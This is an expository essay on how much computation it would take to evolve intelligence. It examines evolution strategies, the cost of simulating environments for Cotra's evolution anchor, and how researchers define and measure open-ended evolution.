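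These results show that evolution strategies are a serious alternative for fine-tuning, but EGGROLL's advantage over GRPO came partly from using less memory, which let it test many more answers at once. Sarkar and colleagues also chose RWKV, a type of model that suits this approach particularly well. On the more common transformer models, EGGROLL only roughly matched GRPO.

### Tuning a model and producing one

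All of these models had already learned language by gradient descent. Fine-tuning only had to adjust abilities that were largely there, and a random change to a trained network often gives another working network. Successful fine-tuning therefore doesn't show that an evolution strategy could have produced the original model. The low effective dimension that may explain why a population of 30 was enough could also result from the earlier training.

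Sarkar and colleagues also used an evolution strategy to train a language model from scratch, which is a better test. The model was a small six-layer network that predicted text one character at a time, and its parameters were whole numbers, which are hard to train by gradient descent. The team tried populations from 2 to 1,048,576, and the smallest did much worse than the larger ones. With the largest population, the model predicted new text better than a transformer trained by gradient descent on the same amount of data at each step. It needed 3.40 bits to encode each character, while the transformer needed 3.58.

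It also took about 180 times as many processor-hours. The transformer was a fairly weak baseline because it used a simpler form of gradient descent than developers normally choose for such models. The experiment shows that an evolution strategy can make up for limited data with extra computation, but it gives little evidence of how the computation needed would grow for a model thousands of times larger.

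In the worst case, the compute an evolution strategy needs grows with the full number of parameters. If gradient descent takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train a network with 10^12 parameters, an evolution strategy would then need more than 10^38 FLOP, which is within three orders of magnitude of the evolution anchor. A low effective dimension would reduce this requirement, but there is less reason to expect one when a network has to learn everything from scratch.

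### Evolving the learning rule

A programmer could also use evolution only to find a learning rule, and let that rule train the network. In *AutoML-Zero* (2020), Real and colleagues at Google evolved short programs that had to set up a model, make predictions and learn from examples. The programs started empty, and mutations added, removed or changed basic mathematical operations. Good programs were rare, in some cases about one in 10^12 even for simple tasks, so random search had little chance of finding one.

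Real and colleagues evolved computer programs to tell apart pairs of image types, and the process rediscovered small neural networks trained by gradient descent. The best program reached about 84 percent accuracy, compared with about 82 percent for a simple network designed by people. It had also evolved several techniques that researchers already used, such as averaging the parameters over training.

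This is good evidence that evolution can find a powerful learning method without being given one. But the programmers had supplied the division into three parts, operations such as matrix multiplication, and thousands of tests that took little compute and had known answers. So they had already built much of the search space that Lin says evolution needs.

Later searches mostly started from methods that people had designed. Co-Reyes and colleagues (2021), in *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, rediscovered a standard learning rule from scratch, but got their best results by starting from an existing algorithm. Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, started from AdamW, a widely used version of gradient descent. They simplified the evolved program by hand to produce Lion, which is simpler than AdamW, uses less memory, and trained some image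 models with as little as a fifth of the computation. More recent systems use language models to write the variations.

These searches were feasible because they evolved short programs and tested them on small tasks. Evolving a rule for learning over a lifetime would require much longer tests. At 10^16 FLOP/s, one five-year trial of the kind Cotra assumed takes more than 10^24 FLOP, so a search that used as much compute as Grok 4's training run could run only about 300 trials.

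## What it costs to simulate the environment

Cotra's evolution anchor counts only the computation that animals' brains performed. Evolution took place in an environment that already existed, but a programmer would have to simulate the air, soil, food and other animals that each animal needed. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, argues that the anchor is therefore too low, possibly by many orders of magnitude. What a neuron does depends on what the animal senses, so a programmer cannot simulate the neurons without simulating the animal's surroundings. Sempere compares this with AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Simulating its games requires simulating the board as well as the player.

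Simulating a Go board takes almost no computation. Sempere doesn't know how large or detailed a world would have to be to produce intelligence, so he gives two examples. The computer recommended for Minecraft, a video game set in a world made of blocks, runs at about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s. A supercomputer built for weather and climate runs at 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s, and it simulates only the atmosphere. He suggests that researchers first estimate the least detailed world in which natural selection could be expected to produce intelligence, then calculate how much computation it would take to simulate that world.

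How much the error matters depends on its size. Sempere reports Misha Yagudin's view that an environment that adds 10 percent to the anchor is within the anchor's margin of error. If the environment takes as much computation as the brains, that is concerning. Ten times as much makes the anchor a mistake, and 10^10 times as much is a disaster.

### Speeds and totals

Both of Sempere's figures are computing speeds, while the anchor is a total amount of computation. Ahuja and Schmidt converted speeds to totals by imagining one machine running for 10^16 seconds, Cotra's rounded figure for the time since the first neurons. For the weather, they used Japan's Earth Simulator, which is older and slower than Sempere's supercomputer. The last row of the table applies the same method to Sempere's machine.

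| Machine | Speed (FLOP/s) | Total over 10^16 seconds (FLOP) | Share of the evolution anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minecraft computer | 5 × 10^11 | 5 × 10^27 | 5 × 10^-14 |
| Earth Simulator | 4 × 10^13 | 4 × 10^29 | 4 × 10^-12 |
| Sempere's weather supercomputer | 6 × 10^16 | 6 × 10^32 | 6 × 10^-9 |

All three totals are negligible beside 10^41 FLOP, but they would matter a great deal if each simulated second required that much computation. Cotra estimates that the brains of all the animals alive at one time perform 10^25 FLOP/s, so an environment that required 5 × 10^27 FLOP per simulated second would take 500 times as much computation as the brains.

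But the totals are negligible only because each covers a single machine. A computer running Minecraft simulates the surroundings of one player, while the anchor is based on 10^21 animals at a time. Running one such computer for each animal would take 5 × 10^48 FLOP, 50 million times the anchor.

According to Ahuja and Schmidt, the Earth Simulator took 1,518 seconds and about 4 × 10^16 FLOP to simulate a day of the planet's atmosphere. That is 57 times faster than real time, and comes to about 5 × 10^11 FLOP per simulated second. Simulating one player's surroundings in Minecraft takes about as much computation, because the weather model divides the air into blocks that are kilometres wide. The size of a world is therefore a poor guide to the computation it needs unless we also know how detailed it is.

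### A computer for every plot of land

One reply to Sempere starts from how much computation the environment could use without changing the anchor much. Suppose it uses 4 × 10^24 FLOP per simulated second, which adds 40 percent to the cost of the brains. Earth's surface is about 5 × 10^14 square metres, so the environment gets

$$\frac{4 \times 10^{24}}{5 \times 10^{14}} = 8 \times 10^{9}\text{ FLOP/s per square metre}$$

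A plot of ten metres by ten would get 8 × 10^11 FLOP/s, more than the Minecraft computer has. That is probably enough to simulate the land, water and weather in detail. The programmer could make this computing power go further by choosing a smaller planet with more habitable land, or by using less computation where there are no animals.

The same budget, divided among 10^21 nematodes, gives each worm only 4,000 FLOP/s for its body and surroundings, less than half of what Cotra allows for its brain. The crude simulation of a body and the ground in the earlier made-up example took 18,000 FLOP per step, so 4,000 FLOP/s would allow one step every four and a half seconds. Giving each worm 10^11 FLOP/s instead would raise the total to 10^48 FLOP. But if only animals about the size of people need detailed surroundings, and there are ten billion of them, each could have 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, which should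 be enough for nearly photorealistic graphics.

Whether the budget is large enough therefore depends on whether the worms matter. If they don't, the programmer can simulate their surroundings crudely, but then there is also little reason to count their brains. At Cotra's rate, the brains of the 10^7 people alive before agriculture performed about 10^22 FLOP/s in total. If only human brains counted, an environment that took 4 × 10^24 FLOP/s would need 400 times as much computation as the brains. That amount seemed small only because it was compared with the computation done by the brains of 10^21 worms.

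If a planet is divided into plots, the computers for neighboring plots have to exchange results constantly and wait for one another, because animals, water and sound cross the boundaries. Sealing the plots off from one another would avoid this, but animals could no longer migrate. Using less computation in empty regions makes it harder to keep the world consistent. For example, if a forest burns down while no animal is near, the program has to store that change so that the forest is still burnt when an animal arrives.

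The FLOP count does not include memory. Storing one kilobyte per square metre of the Earth's surface would take 500 petabytes, and storing one byte per nematode would take 2,000 times as much.

Someone defending the anchor could reply that these problems only make the run slower, while the anchor is about whether that much computation would be enough. That is reasonable if the rerun is a thought experiment, but anyone using the anchor to predict when a rerun will be possible also needs to know how long the run would take.

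### How much detail is enough

The highest estimate comes from *Examining evolution as an upper bound for AGI timelines*, a post by a blogger called Meandering Moose. As Ahuja and Schmidt summarise it, evolution works by changing DNA, so a true upper bound has to include a simulation of molecules. The post assumes one FLOP per atom per second and multiplies by a million to cover other living things and the environment:

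$$10^{10}\text{ people} \times 10^{28}\text{ atoms each} \times 10^{6} \times 10^{16}\text{ seconds} = 10^{60}\text{ FLOP}$$

(The post gives 10^70, which Ahuja and Schmidt think is a typing error.)

This is 19 orders of magnitude above the evolution anchor, but still far too low for a real molecular simulation. Ahuja and Schmidt call the factor of a million arbitrary, and it allows for only as much matter as 10^16 people contain, which is less than a fifth of the mass of the atmosphere. They also point out that atoms affect one another, so the computation needed per atom rises with the number of atoms. Molecular simulations usually advance about a femtosecond (10^-15 seconds) at a time, so even one FLOP per atom per step would bring the total to 10^75 FLOP.

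A genetic algorithm doesn't need any of this, because a program reads the genome and builds the agent directly from it. The estimate of 10^60 is a lower limit on the computation needed to copy nature molecule by molecule, and is little help in estimating how much is needed to evolve intelligence.

Shulman and Bostrom agree that simulating all the microscopic physics would be hopeless, but they doubt that the best environment for evolving intelligence is the one most like nature. They suggest designing an artificial environment that rewards abstract reasoning and general problem-solving over quick reflexes or excellent eyesight. When Shulman and Bostrom wrote, AI programs already worked in very abstract worlds, for example by proving theorems or playing in simple game tournaments. Axelrod's repeated Prisoner's Dilemma was such a world, and simulating it took only a few operations per move.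 But the strategies that evolved there could play only that game, and nobody has shown that a world requiring nearly as little computation can produce general intelligence.

Another way to avoid simulating physics is to put the agents in robots and let them evolve in the real world. Shulman and Bostrom reject this as far too slow and expensive, and estimate that important developments might take millions of years to repeat. If each generation lasted a day, the 6 × 10^8 generations assumed earlier would take 1.6 million years.

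Jennifer Lin takes an intermediate position. She thinks a rerun would need an environment that mimics Earth. According to Ahuja and Schmidt's summary, she doesn't expect simulating one to be a technological obstacle, given the state of virtual reality, but thinks it could take a significant fraction of the total computation, though she doesn't say how large. The anchor would double if the environment took half of the total, and rise tenfold if it took nine-tenths.

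Ahuja and Schmidt originally set out to answer Sempere's question. They spent about 15 hours looking for the least detailed world that might be enough, and then gave up. One idea was to simulate only the detail that human senses can perceive, but this would leave out microorganisms, which may have greatly influenced human evolution. They also realized that the least detailed world would probably be smaller than Earth and have fewer animals. The computation needed to simulate it would then depend on their guesses about what might produce intelligence. The anchor was supposed to avoid such guesses because it was based on what evolution actually used.

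They spent about another five hours trying to estimate how much computation it would take to simulate Earth, based on how much present simulators use. Earth involves vastly more interactions than any simulator handles, and they couldn't tell how the computation would grow with the number of interactions. They were probably right to stop, because Earth is the only environment known to have produced human-level intelligence, and it provides no evidence about how much of its detail was necessary.

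### When the environment costs more than the agent

The cost formula is still useful without an answer to that question. It can be rewritten as

$$\text{total FLOP} = \text{FLOP for controllers} \times \left(1 + \frac{\text{environment FLOP per step}}{\text{controller FLOP per step}}\right)$$

The environment adds little to the total computation if the ratio in the brackets is well below one, and takes up nearly all of it if the ratio is well above one. The table gives the ratio for different animals, assuming each has a whole computer running Minecraft to simulate its surroundings. The honeybee figure assumes a million neurons at 1,000 FLOP/s each, and the other figures are Cotra's.

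| Agent | Controller (FLOP/s) | Environment (FLOP/s) | Ratio of environment to controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nematode | 10^4 | 5 × 10^11 | 50 million |
| Honeybee | 10^9 | 5 × 10^11 | 500 |
| Human | 10^15 | 5 × 10^11 | 0.0005 |

For an animal with 500 million neurons at 1,000 FLOP/s each, simulating the environment takes as much computation as simulating the brain. In a rerun of evolution, this environment would therefore take most of the computation until brains became fairly large. Agents that live together can share one simulation of the land and weather, but each still needs its own body and senses.

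Cotra assumed that running the agent would take most of the computation. Supplying text, images and video to a large network takes almost no computation, and she thought some abstract mathematical worlds could also take little to simulate and still be rich enough for very intelligent agents. She was less sure about agents that need a world with complex physics or other creatures. But as she understood it, programs that play video games already took about as much computation as the games themselves, and she thought larger programs could still learn more from the same games.

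This argument is good for large neural networks but much weaker for the evolution anchor, because the average ancestor in her estimate has a brain that performs only 10,000 FLOP/s. It could still hold if an enormous number of very simple games were enough for evolution, because simulating the environment would then take less compute too.

The balance between the two costs also affects how much the shortcuts in the previous section would save. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, asks what AI developers could have done in 2020 if their computers had been a trillion times faster, which would have given a large project about 10^35 FLOP. One of his suggestions is to fill a planet-sized virtual world with primitive creatures and let them evolve, for a billion simulated years if necessary. The world's physics would be much more realistic than any video game's.

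Kokotajlo uses Cotra's 10^41 FLOP as the compute needed without shortcuts, so he needs to reduce it by a factor of a million. He suggests starting with large-brained land animals, letting creatures pass on some of what they learn to their offspring, and placing monoliths around the world that give food to any creature that solves a reasoning puzzle.

These changes could greatly reduce the number of creatures and generations needed, but simulating the planet could still use up the budget of 10^35 FLOP. Running a computer capable of Minecraft for every 10-by-10-metre plot would take 2.5 × 10^40 FLOP over 10^16 seconds, or 250,000 times the budget, even without any creatures. At the same level of detail, the budget would cover about 2,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Mauritius, with no compute left for brains. The developers would therefore have to accept a much smaller world, a much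 shorter history or much cruder physics.

In the discussion below his post, Kokotajlo says that the physics does not need to be accurate as long as it is complex in the right ways. He named the project after "Crystal Nights", a short story by Greg Egan in which the creators of a virtual world give it physics that is easier to compute and more likely to lead to intelligent life. A commenter adds that people can play video games very well even when the physics differs from the real world's. This suggests that an intelligent agent could adapt to new physics once it had evolved, but it is weaker evidence that such an agent could evolve in a world with physics that is easier to compute, since people evolved in the real world.

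### Faster simulators and learned worlds

Simulators for training robots, such as Nvidia's Isaac Lab, run on graphics processors and can simulate thousands of copies of a small world at once. Each test then needs less hardware, but the serial time doesn't fall. If each world runs at ten times real speed, the earlier example with tests of one simulated day would take about 160,000 years instead of 1,600. The Earth Simulator, at 57 times real speed, would take about 18 million years to simulate a billion years of weather.

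A learned world model replaces the hand-written physics with a neural network that predicts what an agent will see after each action. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, can generate a world from a written description and let a user move around it at 24 frames per second. This saves programmers from writing rules for how each object behaves, but it requires running a large network for every moment of an agent's life.

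Suppose such a network has 10^10 parameters and generates each frame in 1,000 pieces, using two FLOP per parameter for each piece. At 24 frames per second, it performs about 5 × 10^14 FLOP/s, a thousand times as much as the Minecraft computer. These numbers are made up, but with a world model of this size, simulating the environment would take more computation than running the agent until the agent's brain used half the computation that Cotra estimates for a human brain.

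Genie 3 could also keep its worlds consistent for only a few minutes. That might be long enough to test whether an agent can find its way around a room. But if an agent buried some food and came back for it the next day, the simulated world might no longer contain it.

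## What open-ended evolution means and how it is measured

Open-ended evolution keeps producing new and sometimes more complex forms. The genetic algorithm that searched for the largest square is not open-ended, because it has nothing left to find once every genome is 11111. A simulated world would waste computation if its population also soon stopped changing. Researchers in artificial life, a field that studies life by building lifelike systems, have tried for decades to reproduce open-ended evolution in computers.

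Researchers don't agree on what open-ended evolution is. *On Creativity and Open-Endedness* (Soros, Adams and colleagues, 2024) lists several definitions. One requires only that there be far more possible types than individuals in any realistic population. Another requires new kinds of adaptation to new kinds of challenge, and a third requires that complexity be able to increase indefinitely. Axelrod's experiment easily meets the first definition, because its population had only 20 strategies at a time out of 10^21 possible ones. This suggests that the first definition is too weak.

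### Cases that are easy to confuse with it

Optimisation has a fixed goal and can stop when it gets there. Cisneros (2022) argues in *Unsupervised Learning in Complex Systems* that natural evolution has no such goal, and that aiming directly at a distant goal can be counterproductive because the first steps towards it may seem to lead away from it.

A random number generator has no goal, yet it can keep producing new strings for an extremely long time. Standish, in *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, measures complexity by how few alternatives would do the same job. If a program has 80 instructions but 20 of them could be anything without affecting its behavior, its complexity is 60 instructions. By this measure, random strings have no complexity, however new they are, because they are all interchangeable gibberish to a human reader.

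Evolving genomes can get longer without doing more, much as a counter that prints 1, 2, 3 and so on never repeats itself but only ever does one thing. Standish found an example in Tierra, a world of self-replicating programs. The longest programs grew from 80 instructions to 526 during his run, but complexity did not increase. An early program of 80 instructions had a complexity of about 70, while a much later one of 397 instructions had a complexity of 34.

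A population can also diversify without becoming more complex. If every genome has 100 useful bits, there are about 10^30 possible genomes, and a population of a million would need at least 10^24 generations to try them all. It could keep producing new types for longer than any experiment will last, with none more complex than the first. Whether this counts as open-ended depends on whether the definition requires growing complexity.

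Earth's biosphere is the standard example of open-ended evolution, though it cannot continue forever. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (López-Díaz, Rivera Torres and colleagues, 2025) describes the biosphere as "effectively open-ended" on geological timescales. Standish notes that the observation selection effect applies to the biosphere but not to artificial worlds such as Tierra.

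### Evolutionary activity and the neutral shadow

In the 1990s, Mark Bedau and Norman Packard developed a measure based on the idea that useful innovations last. Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, apply it to a simulation in these steps:

1. Choose what to count, such as genotypes (distinct genomes).
2. Give each genotype a counter that goes up by one for every time step in which it exists. A genotype that appears at step 3 and is still present at step 10 has an activity of 8.
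3. Run a "neutral shadow" as a control. Whenever an organism is born or dies in the real run, a randomly chosen organism reproduces or dies in the shadow. The mutation rate is the same, but no genotype can last because it is useful.
4. Find the activity level at which a count is equally likely to come from either run. Above it, a genotype has probably lasted because it is useful. In one run, this level was 210,000 time steps.
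5. Track diversity, the activity of genotypes near that level ("new activity"), and average activity, after subtracting the shadow's activity.

Bedau and colleagues then sort the results into three classes. Class 1 has no adaptive activity. In class 2, useful innovations keep appearing, but diversity stays bounded. In class 3, innovations keep appearing and diversity grows without limit.

Bedau and colleagues tested Echo, a world designed by Holland in which agents fight, trade and mate. When they set the mutation rate close to one, almost every child had a new genotype, but the run looked just like its shadow, so it belonged to class 1. At other settings Echo sometimes reached class 2 but never class 3. The fossil record, measured with data on 7,111 families of organisms, reached class 3. They suspected that no artificial system of the time could reach class 3, though Geb, a simulated world,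 later passed the test.

The comparison has weaknesses. There is no neutral shadow for the history of life, so they assumed that any family with fossils had been well adapted. Recent fossils are also more plentiful than old ones, which exaggerates the growth in diversity. Finally, they counted growth as unbounded only if it was at least linear in time, so diversity that grew with the square root of time would be "bounded" even though it would increase without limit.

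*The MODES Toolbox* (Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues, 2019) describes a more serious problem. Average activity can appear to grow without limit even when nothing new evolves. This happens if one well-adapted genotype survives indefinitely, because its counter keeps rising while the shadow population soon loses that genotype. Using the median instead of the average helps, but the same thing can still happen if more than half of the genotypes persist.

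### Four measures on a small record

Dolson and colleagues treat open-endedness as a matter of degree and measure several signs of it separately. They first remove short-lived mutants with a persistence filter, which keeps a genotype only if it still has descendants a set number of generations later. They also ignore any site in the genome that can be removed or blanked without lowering fitness. Then they calculate:

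- **Change:** how many of the remaining genotypes were not there at the previous check.
- **Novelty:** how many have never been there before.
- **Complexity:** the largest number of useful sites in any one genotype.
- **Ecology:** how diverse and evenly balanced the population is, which they calculate as the Shannon entropy

$$-\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c$$

where *p_c* is the share of the population with genotype *c*.

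In the made-up record below, genotypes A, B and C have three, four and six useful sites. The filter is one generation long, and the table shows only organisms that pass it.

| Generation | Organisms | Change | Novelty | Complexity | Ecology (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A A A A | start | start | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | A A B B | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | B B B B | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | A B C C | 2 | 1 | 6 | 1.5 |

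In generation 4, a mutation brings back A, which counts as change but not novelty. C is new, so it counts as both. The shares are a quarter, a quarter and a half, which gives an entropy of 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.5 bits.

These measures handle some difficult cases well. If genomes only accumulate useless instructions, change stays at zero because the useful sites are the same. If a population diversifies without becoming more complex, novelty and ecology rise while complexity stays flat.

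But a trivial system can still do well on three of the four hallmarks. Suppose fitness is the number of 1s in a genome that can grow without limit. Every added 1 raises fitness by definition, so change, novelty and complexity can continue forever, even though the genomes only gain more 1s. Dolson and colleagues say that their hallmarks may not be sufficient. Their complexity measure also makes fragile genomes look more complex than robust ones. If two sites can each do the same job, removing either one has no effect, so the measure counts neither.

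*Enhanced POET* (2020) introduced another measure, ANNECS, for systems that evolve tasks together with the agents that attempt them. ANNECS is a running total of the new environments that agents have solved. *Augmentative Topology Agents For Open-Ended Learning* (2022) explains that an environment counts only if it is neither too easy nor too hard and some agent eventually solves it.

The total can never fall, so researchers look at whether it is still rising. The original POET's total levelled off after about 20,000 iterations because the system could generate only a limited range of obstacles. The total for Enhanced POET, which had a richer way of describing environments, kept rising with little sign of slowing. A rising total doesn't show that any agent is becoming more general, since a different specialist could solve each environment.

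### Novel but learnable

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness by what an observer can predict. The observer sees a system's products one at a time and tries to predict later ones. If ℓ(*t*, *T*) is the expected error in predicting product *T* after seeing the first *t*, the system is open-ended when it meets two conditions:

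$$\text{novelty: for every } t < T \text{ there is a } T' > T \text{ with } \ell(t,T') > \ell(t,T)$$

$$\text{learnability: for every } t < t' < T,\quad \ell(t',T) < \ell(t,T)$$

Under this definition, an open-ended system always has something further ahead that is harder to predict, but seeing more of its past always improves predictions. The definition does not require evolution, so it also covers science and technology.

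A television showing random static fails the first condition because, once the observer has learned how often each shade appears, later frames are no harder to predict than the next one. If someone keeps switching the television to arbitrary new channels, it always shows something new, but it fails the second condition because earlier channels don't help the observer predict later ones.

Whether the counter is open-ended depends on the observer. An observer who works out the rule makes no more errors, so the counter isn't novel to them. Another observer might always guess that future numbers will equal the last one seen. After *t* numbers, this observer's error in predicting number *T* is *T* − *t*. The error grows as *T* increases and shrinks as *t* increases, so the counter meets both conditions and is open-ended for this observer.

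A system can also fail to be open-ended for an observer who knows too much. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo as open-ended for expert human players, because its new strategies kept surprising them and they could learn from its games. It would not be open-ended for a perfect Go player, who would never be surprised, or for an average player, who would eventually be unable to learn anything from it. Like the perfect player, an observer who could run a fully deterministic simulation ahead of time would not be surprised by anything that evolved in it.

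They reply that the claim becomes objective once the observer is fixed, and anyone can then test it by experiment. That is right, but studies that use different observers will still be hard to compare. They also suggest that all reasonable observers might eventually agree, if being reasonable means approximating Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every program that could have produced the data. This is only a conjecture, and no computer can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly. Susan Stepney and Simon Hickinbotham have argued that open-endedness cannot be quantified.

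No finite test can establish that a system will stay open-ended forever. A deterministic program with a fixed amount of memory must eventually repeat itself, because it has a finite number of states. Hughes and colleagues therefore also define open-endedness over a limited time. For AdA, an agent that trained on a space of 25 billion possible tasks, they put the limit at about a month, because its new abilities began to level off around then.

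### Using a vision-language model as the observer

*Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models* (Kumar, Lu and colleagues, 2024) uses a neural network in place of a human observer. Its method, ASAL, takes pictures of a simulation at intervals as it runs. CLIP, a network trained to match internet images with text, turns each picture into a list of numbers, and ASAL measures how alike two pictures are by how similar their lists are. It compares each picture with the most similar earlier one and averages these similarities. ASAL rates a simulation as more open-ended when this average is lower.

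They applied this to a family of cellular automata, grids of cells that turn on or off according to simple rules. Each rule specifies whether a cell will be on or off in the next step, based on its current state and how many of its neighbors are on, from zero to eight. That makes 18 yes-or-no choices and 262,144 possible rules, few enough to test them all. Conway's Game of Life, famous for the complicated patterns it produces, came in the top 5 percent. This result is reassuring but weak, because the top 5 percent contains about 13,000 rules.

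Comparing frames with CLIP works better than comparing them pixel by pixel, which would count every frame of television static as new. But ASAL measures only novelty, not learnability, so a slideshow of unrelated photographs would score very well. It also cannot detect an improvement that isn't visible in an image, such as a better strategy for the Prisoner's Dilemma. The automata it scored had no populations under selection, so a high score is not evidence of open-ended evolution.

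*Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) extends the method by using a second model, Gemma 3, to generate the next target for the simulation to evolve towards. This may produce longer sequences of new forms, but some of the novelty comes from a model trained on human data.

*Directing Open-Ended Evolution in Artificial Life via Multi-Scale Path Divergence* (2026) criticizes neural-network measures because nobody can interpret them or connect them to physical theories of life. It offers an explicit formula based on how a system changes over time, but leaves a direct comparison with neural-network measures for later work. López-Díaz and colleagues propose a measure based on the repeating cycles a system settles into. It is zero if the system stays in one cycle, and grows with the number of different cycles and how long they last. Neither measure requires a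 human observer, but a system could presumably score high on the second by moving between long cycles without adapting to anything.

### Whether intelligence requires it

Open-ended evolution can continue without producing intelligence. In one laboratory experiment, 12 populations of *E. coli* have evolved for more than 60,000 generations. Dolson and colleagues report that the populations show continuing change, novelty and new ecological relationships, but they are still bacteria. AlphaGo is open-ended for expert players, but it can only play Go. Endless novelty doesn't have to include any particular thing, just as the even numbers go on forever without including 7.

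The best reason for optimism is that the one process known to have produced human-level intelligence was effectively open-ended. Dolson and colleagues think that reproducing more of its dynamics could lead to breakthroughs in general AI. But because of the observation selection effect, this single success is weak evidence that another open-ended process would also produce human-level intelligence.

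It is also unclear whether intelligence requires open-endedness. One argument that it does builds on Cisneros's point about misleading goals. If nobody knows what the intermediate stages of intelligence look like, a search that keeps collecting new forms may find useful ones that a fixed fitness function would reject. Hughes and colleagues argue that any superhuman intelligence must be open-ended, because it would have to keep making discoveries that people had not made. They doubt that it could learn to do so from a fixed dataset, since people rarely record in full how discoveries happen.

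This argument is about what the finished system must do, not how the search that creates it must behave. A genetic algorithm could stop evolving permanently once it had produced an intelligent agent. Hughes and colleagues similarly accept that an AI-designing program built to pass a Turing test would not have to produce anything new afterwards.

They also regarded the language models of 2024 as general but not open-ended, because those models had learned from fixed datasets. This reasoning applies less well to models that also learn by reinforcement learning from their own attempts, but it still suggests that a process that isn't open-ended can produce fairly general abilities. But those abilities came from gradient descent on human writing, which a genetic algorithm starting from scratch would not have. It has to keep producing new forms at least until it reaches intelligence. How hard that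 is depends partly on the fitness function. If someone could write the smooth series of intelligence tests that Legg hoped for, ordinary optimisation might be enough.

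## What an environment must offer for evolution to continue

If nobody can write a series of tests that leads all the way to intelligence, the environment has to keep supplying challenges as the agents improve. Researchers often say that this requires a complex environment, but an environment can be complex in several largely unrelated ways.

### Six kinds of environmental complexity

A world can be large, requiring a lot of computer memory to store. It can have detailed physics and offer many resources to use or tasks to perform. It can also change over time, contain other agents, or let agents alter it, as beavers do when they build dams. Many worlds have only some of these properties.

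| World | Size | Physics | Resources and tasks | Change over time | Other agents | Agents can alter it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mitchell's robot in a room | Small | Almost none | One task | None | No | No |
| Axelrod's strategies playing one another | Tiny | None | One game | As opponents evolve | Yes | No |
| The Earth Simulator's atmosphere | A planet | Realistic weather | None | Constant | No | No |
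| Tierra | Small | None | Memory and processor time | As other programs evolve | Yes | Very little |
| Chromaria, described below | Small | Almost none | Many mixtures of color | As bodies pile up | Yes | Yes |

The weather model takes far more computation than the Prisoner's Dilemma, but nothing could evolve intelligence in it, because it doesn't reward any behavior. Axelrod's two experiments differed only in their opponents, and this changed which strategies evolved. An environment can also change over time without producing anything new. If a world alternates between hot and cold every thousand generations, a population can alternate between thin and thick fur forever.

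These properties have no common unit. We can measure size in bits and physical detail in FLOP per step, but we can't add the two or say how many tasks add as much complexity as one rival. The question of how complex an environment must be is therefore about which properties matter.

### Two lists of requirements

Darwin's ingredients are variation, inheritance and differences in reproduction. Taylor (2015), in *Requirements for Open-Ended Evolution in Natural and Artificial Systems*, argues that sixty years of experiments with digital organisms have shown that these are not enough. He lists five requirements:

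1. Individuals are robust enough to survive until they reproduce.
2. The world allows a practically unlimited variety of individuals and interactions.
3. Parents can produce offspring more complex than themselves.
4. Mutations often lead from one viable individual to another.
5. Something keeps driving the population to change.

The mathematician John von Neumann showed how a machine could meet the third requirement and produce offspring more complex than itself, paradoxical as that sounds. The machine carries a description of itself. It follows the description to build the offspring, then copies it into the offspring without interpreting it. If the description changes, the offspring has a different design and passes the change on. Two organisms can also merge or exchange genes to produce something more complex than either of them.

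The requirements can conflict. In Core War, an early game in which programs competed for control of a computer's memory, programs could overwrite one another. Tierra prevents this, which made long evolutionary runs possible. But Taylor points out that this protection also limits how programs can interact, which weakens the drive for further change.

Soros and Stanley (2014), in *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution*, propose four conditions:

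1. Individuals must meet some minimal criterion before they can reproduce, and it must not be trivial.
2. New individuals create new ways to meet the criterion.
3. Individuals decide for themselves where and how to interact with the world.
4. Nothing in the way the system represents individuals limits their size and complexity.

On Earth, the minimal criterion is to survive and build a copy of oneself. Giraffes could meet it in a new way only after trees had evolved. The third condition follows from the second, because a programmer who can't foresee the new opportunities can't assign individuals to them. Under the first condition, a run can start from random genomes only if at least one of them meets the criterion. Soros and Stanley leave out a fitness function because ranking individuals could eliminate the ones that would lead to later discoveries.

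The two lists overlap a good deal. Taylor's continued drive resembles Condition 2, and his second and third requirements resemble Condition 4. Soros and Stanley think any evolution needs a good genetic encoding, which helps with Taylor's fourth requirement. But Taylor thinks the drive has to begin with selection pressure, for example from competition for a limited resource, while Soros and Stanley think opportunities could be enough, even if every individual that meets the criterion reproduces. Taylor's list has no equivalent of Condition 3. That condition covers plants only if read loosely, since a tree has little influence over where its seeds land.

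Taylor claims that his requirements are both necessary and sufficient, while Soros and Stanley claim only that theirs are necessary. Taylor's claim would be hard to test, because if a population stopped producing new forms, he could always say that it had lacked a drive or a pathway. His requirement of a "drive for continued evolution" also comes close to restating what it is meant to explain. *Conditions for Major Transitions in Biological and Cultural Evolution* (2018) gives another list, which adds fission, fusion and cooperation to Darwin's ingredients. An advantage of Soros and Stanley's conditions is that a programmer can switch some of them off and see what happens.

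### The Chromaria experiments

Soros and Stanley built a two-dimensional world called Chromaria for this purpose. It starts as a white area with colored borders. Each creature is a patch of colored pixels with a 10-by-10 grid of color sensors, a compass and a neural network of up to 30,448 connections. Both the body and the network evolve. A creature has 200 time steps to find a place to plant itself and can try only once.

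The attempt succeeds if the creature's colors are similar enough to the colors its sensors detect. Its body then stays there permanently and becomes part of the ground for later creatures. The creature also joins a queue of up to 100 parents that take turns producing offspring, so successful creatures don't compete to reproduce.

The program compares colors by sorting the pixels into eight colors and adding up the differences between each color's share of the body and its share of the ground. Suppose a creature is half magenta and half white, and the ground is 60 percent magenta, 20 percent white and 20 percent black. The differences are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, which add up to 0.6. This is below the limit of 1, so the creature can plant there.

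This limit of 1 means that about half of the body's color has to match the ground, because each set of shares adds up to 100 percent and the total difference can never exceed 2. Soros and Stanley describe the limit as a difference of 12.5 percent, since 1 is an eighth of 8, which makes it sound much stricter than it is.

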